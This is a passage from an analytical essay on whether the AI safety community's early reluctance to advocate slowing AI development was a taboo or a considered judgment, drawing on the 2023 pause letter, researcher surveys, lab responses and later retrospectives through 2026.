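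The strongest testimony comes from the reviews that LessWrong users write about a year after a post appears. A post needed at least one review to reach the final vote, and only 168 of the 5,330 posts from 2022 reached it, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*. Grace's essay had three reviews. The reviewer who credited it with a large shift in strategy called it one of the most important posts of the year. Another thought it had gone against the prevailing story and done "some of the work of changing the narrative". The third also called it influential, but said their own review was trivial and written only so that people could vote on the post.

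These are the impressions of a few regular readers, and they aren't enough to separate the effect of Grace's essay from that of ChatGPT, released three weeks earlier. ChatGPT reached far more people and made fast progress in AI visible to anyone with an internet connection.

The change had started before ChatGPT. The essays by lc, Borlaug and Alexander, and the one on buying time, all came out earlier. The reviewer who praised Grace's essay most highly remembered reading a draft around mid-2022 and being very hesitant about it. Grace wrote that she had been discussing the subject for many months and that people tended to move towards her view as she argued with them. It seems likely that she gave reasons and a vocabulary to people who were already becoming alarmed, and that ChatGPT greatly increased their number. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* the following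 year, the host introduced her essay as having "preempted" the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause.

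## Did the feared costs arrive once the question became public in 2023?

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. No lab agreed, but people could now begin to see the downsides of asking for a pause.

### The letter and the labs

The institute wanted the labs to spend the six months writing shared safety rules with independent experts. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every important developer, and if the companies could not arrange that quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. In principle this answered the unilateral disarmament argument, since nobody was asking the careful labs to stop alone. The signatories also quoted OpenAI's recent remark that leading developers might at some point need to limit the growth of the computing power they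 used, and wrote that they agreed and that this point had come.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for less than many people assumed. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), more than 30,000 people had signed the letter by September. They included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stuart Russell. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* records that Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, signed as well. Katja Grace also signed. On the podcast Hear This Idea, she said the criticism that stood out to her was that a pause might shrink the leading company's lead and speed up the race afterwards.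 But she thought that even a failed letter would help the next attempt if it got enough attention.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*). Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". In May he told the US Senate that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 within the next six months (The Decoder, 2023, *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*). OpenAI may therefore have come close to doing what the signatories wanted, though it never agreed to. Gizmodo (2023) concluded that the supposed pause had been "more like a firing gun". Google was meanwhile building Gemini, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July.

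Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Semafor that he had never expected an immediate pause and that his main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*).

The letter is only a rough test of the older predictions. ChatGPT had come out four months earlier and investment in AI was growing rapidly, so nobody can say how researchers, companies or voters would have behaved without the letter. And because nobody paused, the episode shows only the harm from asking for a slowdown, which may be much smaller than the harm from getting one. A researcher would probably be angrier about a regulator cancelling their project than about an open letter. The same quarrel might also have done more damage in 2016, when losing $3.3 million would have halved the field's budget, than in 2020, when it would have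 cut the budget by about 7%.

### Did researchers turn against safety?

People in the 2016 EA Forum thread predicted that indifferent researchers would become opponents once they learned that safety advocates wanted to slow them down. AI Impacts happened to survey machine learning researchers before and after the letter, in the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. The second survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents.

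| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted more priority for safety research | 69% | 70% |
| Thought Russell's argument pointed to a very important problem, or one of the most important | 58% | 54% |
| Put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome | 48% | 38% |

Support for safety research held up. With samples of this size, a real fall of more than about three points is unlikely, although the survey may have missed one if the angriest researchers didn't respond. The drop in the last row could be a reaction against alarming publicity, but it could also be because AI Impacts invited authors from more conferences than before. Answers to two questions that were more directly about extinction hardly changed, which makes a reaction against publicity less likely.

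AI Impacts also asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. While 5% wanted progress to be much slower, 16% wanted it much faster. Respondents had to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so a fear of careless rivals doesn't explain why so many preferred faster progress. The earlier surveys had no such question, so it is impossible to tell whether the letter changed anyone's mind.

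If the people who answered the two questions were similar, these figures imply that at least half of those who wanted more safety research did not want slower progress.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the pause letter had done harm. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), he says its authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the AI developers they needed. Hoffman had a commercial interest in the issue, but he also knew many developers. If he was right, the damage did not affect how researchers in general felt about safety work.

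The call for a pause did not stop the heads of the labs from endorsing the community's central concern either. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it, and Fortune (2023) noted that many leading figures who had not signed the earlier letter also did. This is good evidence that the letter had not made AI risk disreputable. However, the statement did not mention the pace of AI, so executives could sign it without agreeing to slow down.

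Later surveys found that many experts doubted the danger, but few were hostile to safety work. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. Although 43% thought people generally overstated catastrophic risks, only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Only a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and about 9% of the sample were safety researchers, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

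*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risks. That figure excludes people who put extinction second, but most researchers had evidently not adopted the safety community's priorities.

By the end of 2026, many AI researchers wanted to slow down AI development. In July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development if the risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). In a new survey reported in November, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and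 catastrophic risk*).

The 2023 and 2026 questions differ, so the change from 35% to over half is only a rough guide. It also does not show that campaigners persuaded researchers, because the systems became far more capable and alarming in the meantime. But Scott Alexander had feared that researchers would come to see safety advocates as Texas oilmen see environmentalists, and the fact that researchers have signed petitions for slower AI development suggests that this did not generally happen.

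### Safety work at the labs

People had also worried about losing money, access and influence, but funding continued. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into its work on transformative AI since January 2024, about four times what 80,000 Hours estimated the whole field spent in 2020. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. Most of the funding came from donors who already believed in the cause, though, so it is weak evidence about the labs' goodwill.

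Researchers inside the labs lost some freedom to publish. Transformer dates the change to around 2022, when DeepMind and OpenAI began to commercialise their work, so the letter cannot have started it. A former OpenAI employee describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. Safety advocates had wanted the labs to publish less about capabilities, but the new secrecy also covered bad news about safety.

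After the letter, in July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning superintelligent AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The cause looks like commercial pressure rather than punishment for anyone's campaign.

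Helen Toner's experience on OpenAI's board was closer to what people had feared. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that compared the release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. Although the paper's criticism of OpenAI's haste was measured, Altman, the chief executive, complained about it. The next month Toner and three other directors dismissed him. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, he returned within days, and she lost her seat. The directors' main stated complaint was that Altman had not been candid with them, so she did not lose her seat simply for criticising the company.

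By 2026 the chief executives were themselves calling for slower progress. On 12 September, days after an Anthropic employee quit over safety, Amodei published an essay arguing that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed. Amodei had also signed a July petition that AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) describes as a call for the US government to help.

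Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, opposed the idea (Huamani 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Zuckerberg thought each lab should set its own safe pace, and Huang wanted no new laws at all. This is close to the split Alexander expected in 2022, when he wrote that only DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were capable of feeling much shame. It supports his view that pressure would work unevenly and explains why Amodei wanted governments involved.

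How much the executives will give up is unclear. Altman said that progress would still be rapid, only "slower than it otherwise could be". A company that is ahead has something to gain from rules that keep every company in its current position, and EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether the proposal is a safety pause or a strategic retreat.

As part of his plan, Amodei wanted labs to let independent evaluators work on site, with offices, badges and company laptops. This was more access than safety researchers had hoped for in 2022. According to Huamani, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to it.

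Six months earlier, as Transformer reported, protesters had stood outside Anthropic's office with placards, including one calling for a pause. Grace had suggested something similar in 2022, in which outsiders would demand a slowdown while safety researchers kept their relationships with the labs. At least in this case, the protest did not stop the company from offering independent evaluators a place inside.

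### The backlash

Politicians at first took more interest in AI risk. In the six months after the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, Congress held hearings, the White House called emergency meetings and the European Union strengthened its draft AI law. The institute, which had an obvious interest in the connection, listed all of these as developments since its letter. The EU had been working on its law since 2021, but the call for a pause had clearly not made many politicians unwilling to discuss AI risk.

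Effective accelerationism, a movement to advance AI and other technology as quickly as possible, had formed online in 2022, before the letter gave it a clear opponent. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen argued in a manifesto that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and that letting people die for lack of an AI that could have saved them was "a form of murder". Field observed that by 2025 people were calling each other "doomer" and "accelerationist".

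The better-funded opposition came from industry, and much of it targeted proposals far milder than a pause, so modest demands gave safety advocates little protection. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm all opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, claims to have raised $140 million, though its reported total is just over $75 million, according to Transformer. Companies with this much at stake would probably have fought regulation even if nobody had mentioned a pause.

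President Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, but people who openly favour delay still have an audience in Washington. Thomas Larsen, one of the three who argued for buying time in 2022, later helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario that Vice President JD Vance read. In July 2026, Larsen and five co-authors proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

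Another cost, which had hardly come up in the earlier arguments about goodwill, was the risk of violence. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. One man's alleged crime is no reason for everyone else to stay silent, but anyone who tells the public that a few companies may kill them has to expect some unstable listeners.

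### Could the public be persuaded?

Steven Byrnes had expected voters to side with technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. But in an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), which reported the poll, described concern in both parties. About eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

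Grace plausibly attributed the community's mistake to its members judging the public by the intellectuals they knew. Many of those intellectuals had already heard the arguments about AI risk and had some reason to reject them, whereas someone running a shop has no such reason. Grace once discussed AI risk with a woman who was showing her make-up in Sephora, and found her fairly worried. The reaction to the 2023 letter made Grace more confident that many people see the danger easily.

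But the polls don't show that safety advocates persuaded the public. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, a worry that doesn't depend on arguments about superintelligence. Getting a president to act is also much harder than telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast. Some 67% of those polled disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and he had not changed course.

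The failure of the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause did not make people less willing to sign the next appeal. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. That is a much stronger demand, and 134,015 people have signed it, about four times as many as signed the 2023 letter. The general public seems to want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 CBS News poll of Americans.

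## Was the silence a taboo or a considered judgment?

A taboo is a norm against raising a subject, and people follow it at least partly because they expect disapproval if they don't. A considered judgment is a conclusion that people reach by weighing reasons and give up if those reasons turn out to be bad. The two can look the same from outside, because someone who has carefully concluded that talk of a slowdown does harm will also discourage others from talking about it.

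### How to tell them apart

Some questions help to separate them:

- Did people write down their reasons where others could challenge them?
- Did anyone who raised the subject suffer for it, or expect to?
- Did people say different things in private and in public?
- How fast did opinion move once somebody spoke up? People who have been hiding a view can announce it as soon as it looks safe, but people who disagree have to be persuaded.

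The community recorded its reasons fairly well. Nick Beckstead published his model in 2015, the 2016 EA Forum thread contains a numerical argument and replies to it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky explained in 2021 why he expected a campaign of public fear to fail. People interested in governance also discussed permanently giving up certain kinds of AI. According to *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, the more pessimistic people are about alignment, the more they should prefer such "containment". This argument is close to lc's, but it dates from the very end of the period.

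But the published arguments were modest. Beckstead found the net effect of faster AI unclear, and the 2016 commenter concluded only that safety research was a better use of effort while the field was tiny. Neither is a reason to dismiss the idea of a slowdown altogether. Yet Grace found that the usual answer was "of course not", and that people then seemed to avoid thinking about it further. They were much surer of this answer than the written arguments justified, so something besides argument was probably sustaining it.

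### What lc's readers reported

lc's claim in April 2022 that slowing AI was "taboo" started an argument in the comments between people who were in a good position to know.

One reader agreed, and described feeling "inhibited in some not-very-verbal, not-very-explicit way" when trying to think about the idea. The reader compared this to a moment early in the COVID pandemic when a shop clerk asked why they were buying so many canned goods. The reader is describing embarrassment about doing something that may be sensible but looks odd, rather than fear of losing a job. Another reader thought "taboo" was a bit strong but had immediately understood what lc meant.

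Another reader described an unwritten rule against alienating powerful groups, which people enforced strongly but never openly acknowledged. The reader's example was the top comment on lc's essay, in which the commenter urged people to treat AI researchers as future allies. This is a poor example, because the commenter gave reasons at length and lc agreed with much of the comment. The reader also alleged that an effective altruist organisation had quietly blacklisted people from a documentary about COVID for being too disrespectful towards governments. That would be a real punishment, but the claim is unsupported and isn't about AI. Nobody in the discussion named a person who had lost a job or a grant for wanting slower AI.

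Other readers had felt no pressure. One thought the idea was obvious, had been "continuously surprised" that people didn't discuss it more, and was surprised to hear that anybody felt inhibited.

lc gave way when challenged. "You're right that it's not actually taboo," lc wrote, and explained that the word had come from meeting "a lot of weird resistance" when raising the subject. The retraction counts against any claim that the community forbade the topic. It doesn't explain the resistance, though, and lc kept "quasi-taboo" in the essay. Grace, who used the same word, thought a quasi-taboo might explain much of the silence but would need explaining in its turn, and she suspected that people worried about being uncooperative.

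All this testimony comes from a few people who chose to comment under an essay that had already raised the question. Anyone who felt strongly inhibited was probably less likely to comment.

### Five years of private discussion

The person who made lc back down was apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the scenario *AI 2027*. He had discussed the idea with various people, off and on, for five years. He wrote that they took it seriously, and that an idea isn't taboo just because people disagree with it or don't take it seriously enough.

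He was also the commenter who had long opposed calling for bans because he did not want to antagonise the industry. He changed his mind once he expected AGI sooner and stopped assuming that bans would get easier as it approached.

Kokotajlo's account is the best evidence that the silence was a considered judgment. His position rested on two beliefs, and he gave it up when those beliefs changed. He kept discussing AI's pace publicly, and on a Lawfare podcast he described *AI 2027* as his group's best guess, at each step, of what would happen next. In 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. In Axios's summary, people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

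Others changed their minds in a similar way. Before ChatGPT, one EA Forum user was slightly against talking to governments about AGI, fearing that they would invest in it and bring it closer. After ChatGPT started a race anyway, the user saw little left to lose and came to think that talking to governments was one of the best options. Another person admitted to having been generally pessimistic about policy from around 2018 to 2021, in reply to a critic who said that he and others had argued against such pessimism at the time, so there was a real debate.

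But Kokotajlo's five years of discussion happened mostly out of public view, and his reason for opposing bans was also a reason not to talk about them publicly. People who knew him could hear the arguments and dispute them, while those who only read the forums saw very little and might meet "weird resistance" if they raised the subject. He and lc may both have described their experience accurately.

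### Did people secretly agree with each other?

One reader of lc's essay noticed that most people seemed to agree with it, and wondered whether the consensus against slowing AI was real or only a "signaling equilibrium", in which people profess a view because it makes them look good to others who profess it too.

Social scientists use the term pluralistic ignorance for a closely related situation, in which many people privately doubt a norm but each believes that the others accept it. Suppose that 60 out of 100 researchers think a slowdown deserves serious attention. Each of them guesses that only 10 think so, and would raise the subject only if they believed at least 30 did. Nobody raises it, so nobody discovers that the guess is wrong. If someone then posts an essay that gets a lot of visible support, the guesses rise above 30 and all 60 can speak at once.

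To test this properly, we would need to know what members thought before 2022 about slowing AI, and what they believed other members thought. Nobody seems to have asked them, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

The response to lc's essay fits the idea of a taboo. It became the most popular LessWrong post of its month, more than seven months before ChatGPT's release. A later reviewer called it "blindingly obvious" and thought the subject had been outside the range of acceptable opinion for too long. But people also upvote essays they find interesting without agreeing with them, and the voters weren't a cross-section of the site. One reader who doubted the consensus had assumed from the title that the essay was about keeping an AI sealed inside a computer, and thought others might have skipped it for that reason.

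Other evidence is harder to explain as a taboo. If people had secretly favoured a slowdown all along, they should have been relieved by the essays of 2022. Some were, but others had to be persuaded. Kokotajlo had sincerely opposed the idea, a reader of Grace's draft was very hesitant about it, and Grace wrote that people moved towards her view as she argued with them. People who changed their minds during an argument weren't hiding agreement beforehand, although they may never have examined the question.

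Thinking they were alone also doesn't explain the silence of the people who agreed with Kerry Vaughan about the labs but told him not to say so. They knew he shared their view and still preferred silence, perhaps out of strategy or fear.

*What if we just didn't build AGI?* describes a broader version of the idea, in which everyone might privately agree that racing to AGI is madness, but nobody wants to urge caution "while others surge ahead". This combines pluralistic ignorance with the fear of falling behind. Pluralistic ignorance ends when people learn what the others think, but a developer who fears falling behind may keep racing even after learning that every rival would prefer to stop, because it can't be sure that they will.

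Some ordinary forum readers thought slowing AI was an obvious idea and couldn't understand why nobody mentioned it. Pluralistic ignorance probably describes them, but not the best-known opponents of a campaign, who had given their reasons.

### Other reasons for saying nothing

Many people may not have wanted AI to slow down. In a reply to Scott Alexander on AI Impacts' blog, Jeffrey Heninger argued that safety researchers and capabilities researchers belong to the same community because they want the same future. In his view, both groups think that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI is the most useful tool for building it, and they disagree mainly about how hard AGI will be to align.

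Heninger compared safety researchers to environmentalists who accept fossil fuels and want oil pipelines that don't spill. Most environmentalists are not like this. Many want abundant energy from other sources, and some want people to use less of it. "How much compute do you need to colonize the stars?" Heninger asked. He wished more people who cared about progress would refuse to accept that AGI was inevitable and ask whether curing diseases or settling space required it.

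His explanation accounts for why safety researchers so often joined or founded AI companies, which a taboo can't easily explain. People who obey a taboo keep quiet about a project they dislike, but they don't usually work on it. In the discussion of a later retrospective, Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, pointed out that around 2013 MIRI itself planned to build a friendly, self-improving AI with a small team. Other participants disputed how long MIRI kept this plan. An organisation that hoped to build AGI first had an obvious reason not to campaign against building it.

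However, someone who wants AGI eventually may still want it later. A person who hopes AGI will bring utopia but thinks it may kill everyone should welcome extra time to get it right. Heninger's explanation therefore works best for people who thought the danger was small or that delay wouldn't reduce it.

Grace suggested a more personal reason for haste. Waiting a little longer for utopia makes hardly any difference to future generations, but people alive now might die just before AI could have given them very long lives. We can estimate how strong this motive should be. An American aged 35 has roughly a 2% chance of dying within ten years. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise brings immortality, building it now gives that person a 90% chance of a very long life. Waiting ten years gives a better chance if the risk from AI falls to *p*, where

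0.98 × (1 − *p*) > 0.9,

so *p* has to be below about 8.2%. In Beckstead's illustration, ten more years of research would reduce it to about 7.1%. Even a completely selfish 35-year-old should therefore prefer to wait. For a 70-year-old, whose chance of dying in the meantime is more like 25%, no reduction in the risk would be enough. Most of the community was young, so this hope may have influenced people, but on these numbers it wasn't a good reason for most of them to oppose a delay.

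Some of Grace's other suggestions are about identity and taste. People who were grateful for what technology had done for humanity found it painful to appear on the side of the Luddites. Others thought working out how minds work was a deep and fascinating project and wanted to be part of it. One of lc's readers admitted that, after hundreds of hours reading warnings about AI, they wanted the satisfaction of telling people "See? Told you so!" The reader wondered how many others didn't want AI to slow down because its progress kept proving them right.

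Because some people who favoured slowing AI thought it unwise to say so, the number of public advocates is a poor guide to what the community believed. Roughly 300 people worked on AI risk in 2022. If 10% of them favoured a slowdown and a fifth of those said so publicly, there would be six public advocates. Even if 60% favoured one, there would still be only about five if 3% of those said so.

Kokotajlo's comment hints at another reason for holding back, the unilateralist's curse. If many people can each take an action that affects everybody, the one who is most mistaken about its merits may go ahead. Suppose 20 people consider launching a harmful campaign, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would help. The chance that at least one of them launches it is

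1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

Kokotajlo therefore wanted a well-coordinated group, not "lone wolves", to do the work after a lot of planning. His concern is a good reason to consult others before contacting DeepMind's staff or starting a campaign. But when people apply the same caution to discussing the idea at all, they lose the only way of finding out what others think.

### Judgments from 2025 and 2026

Later criticism of the community's caution has mostly been harsh. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, the institute's president, wrote that many people in the community were being "far too cowardly", especially in policy work. He described a dinner where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest remark anyone made was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied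 that they were worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity and thought the process might start in as little as three years.

Soares also had some evidence from seeking endorsements for his forthcoming book with Yudkowsky, which argues bluntly that superintelligence would kill everyone. They approached seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most of the people in AI and most of the elected officials they asked declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately but would not endorse it publicly, the same behaviour Soares criticised in his colleagues.

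A friend of Soares who had helped draft California's vetoed AI safety bill disagreed with him about why it failed. The friend thought it was slightly too controversial. Soares, who had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction, thought politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry. He admitted that the evidence didn't distinguish between these explanations. The book's reception made the friend somewhat more hopeful about speaking bluntly, though still aware that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. That caution applies even more to 2016, when an audience of AI researchers and officials laughed at the idea of going slowly.

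According to a reader's summary of the essay, Soares suspected that people confused "I would be uncomfortable saying this" with "it would go badly if I said this". If he is right, people can obey a taboo while sincerely believing they have made a strategic judgment, and asking them for their reasons won't reveal the difference. Someone who recommended the essay to other LessWrong readers admitted they had been more cautious than they now wished, partly because the prevailing advice was to be careful.

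In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, blamed the community's "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people". While writing, he looked again at an old post by Adam Shimi, one of the few before ChatGPT to discuss the lack of criticism of AI companies. He found that he had strongly downvoted it, which on LessWrong counts for more than an ordinary downvote. He thought he had done so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI, and he was horrified by how "sycophantic" he had been.

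The downvote is the clearest known case of somebody trying to suppress the subject out of fear, though it was a small penalty and the post was about criticising the labs rather than slowing AI. Ngo also understood that Paul Christiano, while working at OpenAI, had privately opposed its plan to build larger language models, but Ngo could find no public criticism from him in those years. Ngo acknowledged that employees don't normally criticise their employer in public, but he thought that leaders of a movement should be willing to.

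Readers of his companion post, also called *What just happened?*, were divided. One thought that drawing attention to AGI would always lead some people to race towards it, and that advancing capabilities was easier than advancing alignment. If the community had no better option, this reader argued, it was "not clear that mistakes were made". Another defended the decision to stay close to the labs, arguing that a leading AI company now took the danger seriously and would probably support efforts to pause. Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 for slower progress gives this defence some support. A third reader thought the community had been too clever and should have followed rules a five-year-old would understand, such as "don't lie or strategically hide your views".

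*Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* offered a more sympathetic answer to Ngo. On this account, people may have avoided fights with the labs because they would have lost. If winning a dispute inside a company takes half its staff and only 5% are on your side, recruiting makes more sense than fighting. The writer counted six major struggles at OpenAI and thought people concerned about safety had won only two.

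The writer also suggested a pledge that takes effect only once enough people have signed it. This would have been a good test of the silence before 2022, because nobody would have had to speak alone. The number of signatures would have shown whether the cautious were right about their weakness or had misjudged their colleagues. There is no well-known example of anyone in the community trying this during the period.

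*An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI*, apparently from 2025, still reports "surprisingly little open discussion" of slowing AI, and its writer felt that people who supported it were implicitly seen as fringe or radical. The letter lists jobs, funding and friends among the things a person might lose by speaking out, but gives no example of someone who had lost them. It suggests that one of the strongest reasons for silence was a belief that speaking would be useless or counterproductive. That belief is a judgment, though people who hold it may never have tested it.

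### A judgment that became a habit

The silence began as a considered judgment, and something like a taboo grew out of it. When people conclude that a subject is too damaging to discuss, they stop explaining why, and newcomers who learn the rule without the reasons can't tell when those reasons have stopped applying. lc, for example, had picked up the rule "informally".

The balance between taboo and judgment depended on where people worked. Yudkowsky was the least constrained by a taboo, since he discussed a campaign of public fear in detail and published the conversation. Policy researchers mostly kept quiet as a strategy. Around 2023, someone in contact with them often heard that they supported strong regulation but were "not allowed to say it", which suggests pressure from employers or allies as well as private judgment. Ngo's talk of fear is most believable for people in the labs, who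 could offend colleagues or lose their jobs. "Quasi-taboo" best describes ordinary forum members, who had the least to lose but also the least access to the private arguments.

In 2015 and 2016 the case for not advocating a slowdown was reasonable, and people made it openly enough for others to dispute. The field was tiny, and being interested in AI safety could embarrass a researcher. That position became harder to defend between about 2018 and 2021, as the safety field grew, machine learning researchers became more sympathetic and GPT-3 showed how quickly AI was improving. Few people publicly reconsidered it. If there was ever a taboo, it was strongest in these years.

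The taboo was never very strong, since a single essay broke it. A pseudonymous writer published the essay in 2022, and readers upvoted it. Some readers objected, but they did so with arguments.

By 2026 the subject was clearly not forbidden. In September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). People in the safety community had once used the same objection to end private conversations about slowing down.
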